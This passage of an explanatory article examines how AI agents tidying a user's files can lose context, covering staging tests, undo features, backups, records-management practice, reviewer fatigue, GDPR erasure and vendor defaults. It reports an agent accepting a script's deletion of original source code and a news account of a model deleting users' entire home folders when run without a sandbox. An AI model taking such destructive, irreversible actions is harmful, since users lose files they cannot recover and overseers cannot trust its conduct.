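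In the other three cases, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but assumed it was a normal part of publishing software. YoloFS still held the changes in staging, so a user could have rejected them.

The second test had 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or moving a file:

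| Agent | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code without making it less successful, though Codex interrupted people just as rarely. The overhead was also small, at an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files in a separate test.

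These are good results for a design that also makes changes reversible, but the tests were very different from reorganizing a person's records. The projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A program answered the permission requests in the routine tasks, and no human reviewed the staged changes in either test. So the three remaining tasks show that a user could have rejected the damage, but not whether users would do so.

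Lost context would probably be harder to catch than any of the 11 cases. A list of changes for the Ortega folder would include "Renamed: paid/IMG_2051.jpg → Images/Hardware Receipt.jpg". That line looks fine, and the change is exactly what the carpenter asked for. The agent that accepted the deleted source code did so because the change seemed to fit the task, as nearly every loss from tidying does.

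Staging also stops protecting files once the user commits, which may be only a few minutes after the agent finishes. The carpenter might need the old paths two years later, so someone would have to save the list of renames before committing.

### Undo buttons, version history and backups

Most people don't have YoloFS, but many have some way to get old files back. The undo features in coding agents are the least useful here because they're designed for recent mistakes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that saves each file's contents before changing it and can reverse the change with one command. Its quick undo list holds 50 operations, though OpenDev also writes a log to disk and takes separate snapshots. Fifty has been enough for programmers, who rarely undo more than the last dozen or so, but one tidying session can move 2,200 files.

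Version history in cloud storage usually tracks the contents of each file separately. It can restore last week's wording of a contract, but may not return the contract to its previous folder. Git tracks a whole project, but it can misidentify renamed files because it detects them by comparing contents, and it doesn't store empty folders or modified dates. Zhong and colleagues add that Git misses files outside the project and keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete.

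A full backup from the day before is much better, because it has every name, folder and modified date. It's the best option for someone who won't follow an eight-step procedure. Its main weakness is that it may be deleted before it's needed. Apple's Time Machine, for example, deletes its oldest backups when the disk fills up, and the carpenter may not discover the problem for two years. Restoring the whole disk would also wipe out the work done since, so the old folder should be restored to a separate location. Syncing a folder to other devices doesn't replace a backup, because it copies the agent's new arrangement to all of them.

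### How records managers reorganize shared drives

Records managers have been reorganizing messy drives without agents for years, in much the same order. The University of Washington advises its offices to start with a spreadsheet of every file's name and path, with dates and authors if possible. Staff then work out who uses the files and why, build the new structure in a "sandbox" outside the existing system, and get comments from those users before moving anything.

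Mackenzie Ryan, a reference librarian at the Texas State Library, led a similar project for a department's shared folder. Staff listed each folder and the purpose of its records, and matched the new structure to the library's retention schedule, which sets how long to keep each type of record. They made the changes in three phases, with a meeting after each, and put README files in folders to explain abbreviations and retention periods. A little over a year after the last phase, the structure was still working with few problems.

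Both projects group files by the work they belong to, which preserves far more context than sorting by file type. Most of the time in both projects goes to asking people about the files. An agent that starts moving files 30 seconds after the request skips this step.

The university's advice on deletion conflicts with the procedure above. The university tells offices to delete redundant, out-of-date and transitory files before moving the rest. Staff must first check for "destruction holds", which are legal holds that also cover audits and requests for public records. Deleting first makes sense for an office with a retention schedule and people who know the files, but it's riskier for an agent. The university counts earlier drafts of finished documents as redundant, so an agent following that rule would delete the carpenter's revised quote first.

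The University of Washington suggests a read-only "pending deletion" folder for files that people can't agree on or don't have time to review. Anyone who needs a file moves it back into the new system, and the office deletes the rest after a set period, one year for obsolete files and up to about six for unreviewed ones. A note in the folder gives the date and the names of the people who approved it. The university treats this as a last resort, but it would make a good default for an agent. However, evidence often sits unused for years before anyone needs it, so a year without use doesn't prove that a file is worthless.

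### Clutter and storage

People ask agents to tidy because they want less clutter. Moving files and keeping a map of their original locations largely achieves this without removing anything, because the carpenter sees only the new folders and one small list. An index alone leaves the mess where it was. Clutter also harms evidence. The University of Washington lists fewer lost documents and fewer late or incomplete answers to audits and lawsuits among the benefits of good filing.

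A second copy of some collections takes a lot of storage. If each of the carpenter's 40 jobs has ten photographs of four megabytes, copying everything takes only 1.6 gigabytes, but a video producer with 10 terabytes of files would need another 10 terabytes. Moving files with a map needs no second copy, so the producer can keep a record of the old order in a text file.

### Reviewers who approve without reading

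The procedure relies on a person looking at the plan, but there's good evidence that people stop looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

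The testers weren't working on their own files, so they may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, these factors are unlikely to fully explain such a large difference.

In the same data, users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented. This gives the procedure some support, because it suggests that people give more thought to one decision about a plan than to hundreds of decisions about commands. But people may also reject a plan without reading it carefully, or because it is dull or too long.

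The plan still has to be short, because checking 2,200 moves at three seconds a line would take nearly two hours. An agent could group the moves into patterns, such as "400 photographs move from 40 job folders into one", and separately list the folder names that would disappear. The carpenter might well pause on seeing "paid" in that list.

Anthropic's automated check doesn't replace this review because it looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Moving a receipt from "paid" to "Images" doesn't look like any of these. The map matters more than the review because people will sometimes approve a bad plan, and the map preserves the original order even if nobody read the plan.

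### When the law requires deletion

Keeping everything forever can be illegal. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an organization may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the organization no longer needs it. Both rules cover a sole trader's business records, but not purely personal or household files.

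The right to erasure has exceptions, including data that the organization must keep by law or needs for legal claims. Suppose a German carpenter has a customer's invoice and an application from an apprenticeship applicant who was turned down. If both people ask for erasure, the carpenter must keep the invoice for the eight years that tax law requires. The carpenter may keep the application only while it is needed, for instance to answer a discrimination claim, and must then delete it.

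An agent that never deletes anything would therefore put that carpenter in breach of the law. If deletion is separate from tidying, the carpenter can still delete the application, as a decision about that file with a reason and a date. The delay before deletion has to be short, because organizations normally have a month to respond to an erasure request. A year in "pending deletion" would be too long.

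Deletion must also cover every copy. An application could remain in the reorganized copy, a summary of all the applicants, a backup, and a filename in the map. This is the best privacy argument against making copies. But the manifest makes erasure easier, since a search for the file's hash finds exact copies under any name, and the map lists its derivatives. Afterwards, the carpenter can replace the entry with something like "file 212, job application, deleted 3 March 2027, no longer needed", without the applicant's name or the hash.

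### When an agent should ask, and when it should refuse

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, a model should consider backing up the current state, trying a dry run and writing down how to reverse what it did. In one example, a user asks for help deleting old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to archive them instead, so the user can recover them if the model makes a mistake.

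The document also warns against asking too often, because people get into the habit of confirming everything. This is a reason to ask a few questions at the start, such as those in step 2 of the procedure and whether any of the files belong to someone else.

While reorganizing, an agent should stop and ask before any move that would let new people read a file or leave two files with the same name.

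Refusing to delete files is harder to justify, because they belong to the user. If the carpenter asks an agent to delete 300 blurry holiday photographs, it should delete them. It should refuse if the user has mentioned a legal hold that covers the files, or wants them gone before an investigator sees them. A vague request such as "tidy this up" isn't permission to delete anything, so the agent can finish the tidying and leave a list of suggested deletions.

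Developers have chosen different defaults for permanent deletion, sometimes within one company. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, can't permanently delete files, according to Anthropic, but Cowork can after asking the user for permission. *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that the request for permission doesn't cover "computer use", in which Claude clicks and types in the user's own apps and can reach files outside the folders the user connected. The page advises people to give Claude a dedicated working folder and keep backups of important files.

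The safety of a user's files with OpenAI's coding agent depends heavily on which mode the user picks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that in a handful of cases the model, running without a sandbox, tried to redefine where temporary files go and deleted the user's entire home folder. OpenAI called it an honest mistake that shouldn't happen even in that mode, and said it would add safeguards and steer people towards safer settings. The deletions came after the company had published its advice about reversible steps, so written principles clearly aren't enough to prevent this kind of loss.

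These defaults all concern deletion, and none would have kept the carpenter's receipt in "paid" or recorded that it had been there. A product could automatically save a manifest before an agent moves any files. This would add no prompts and take a few seconds for most folders.
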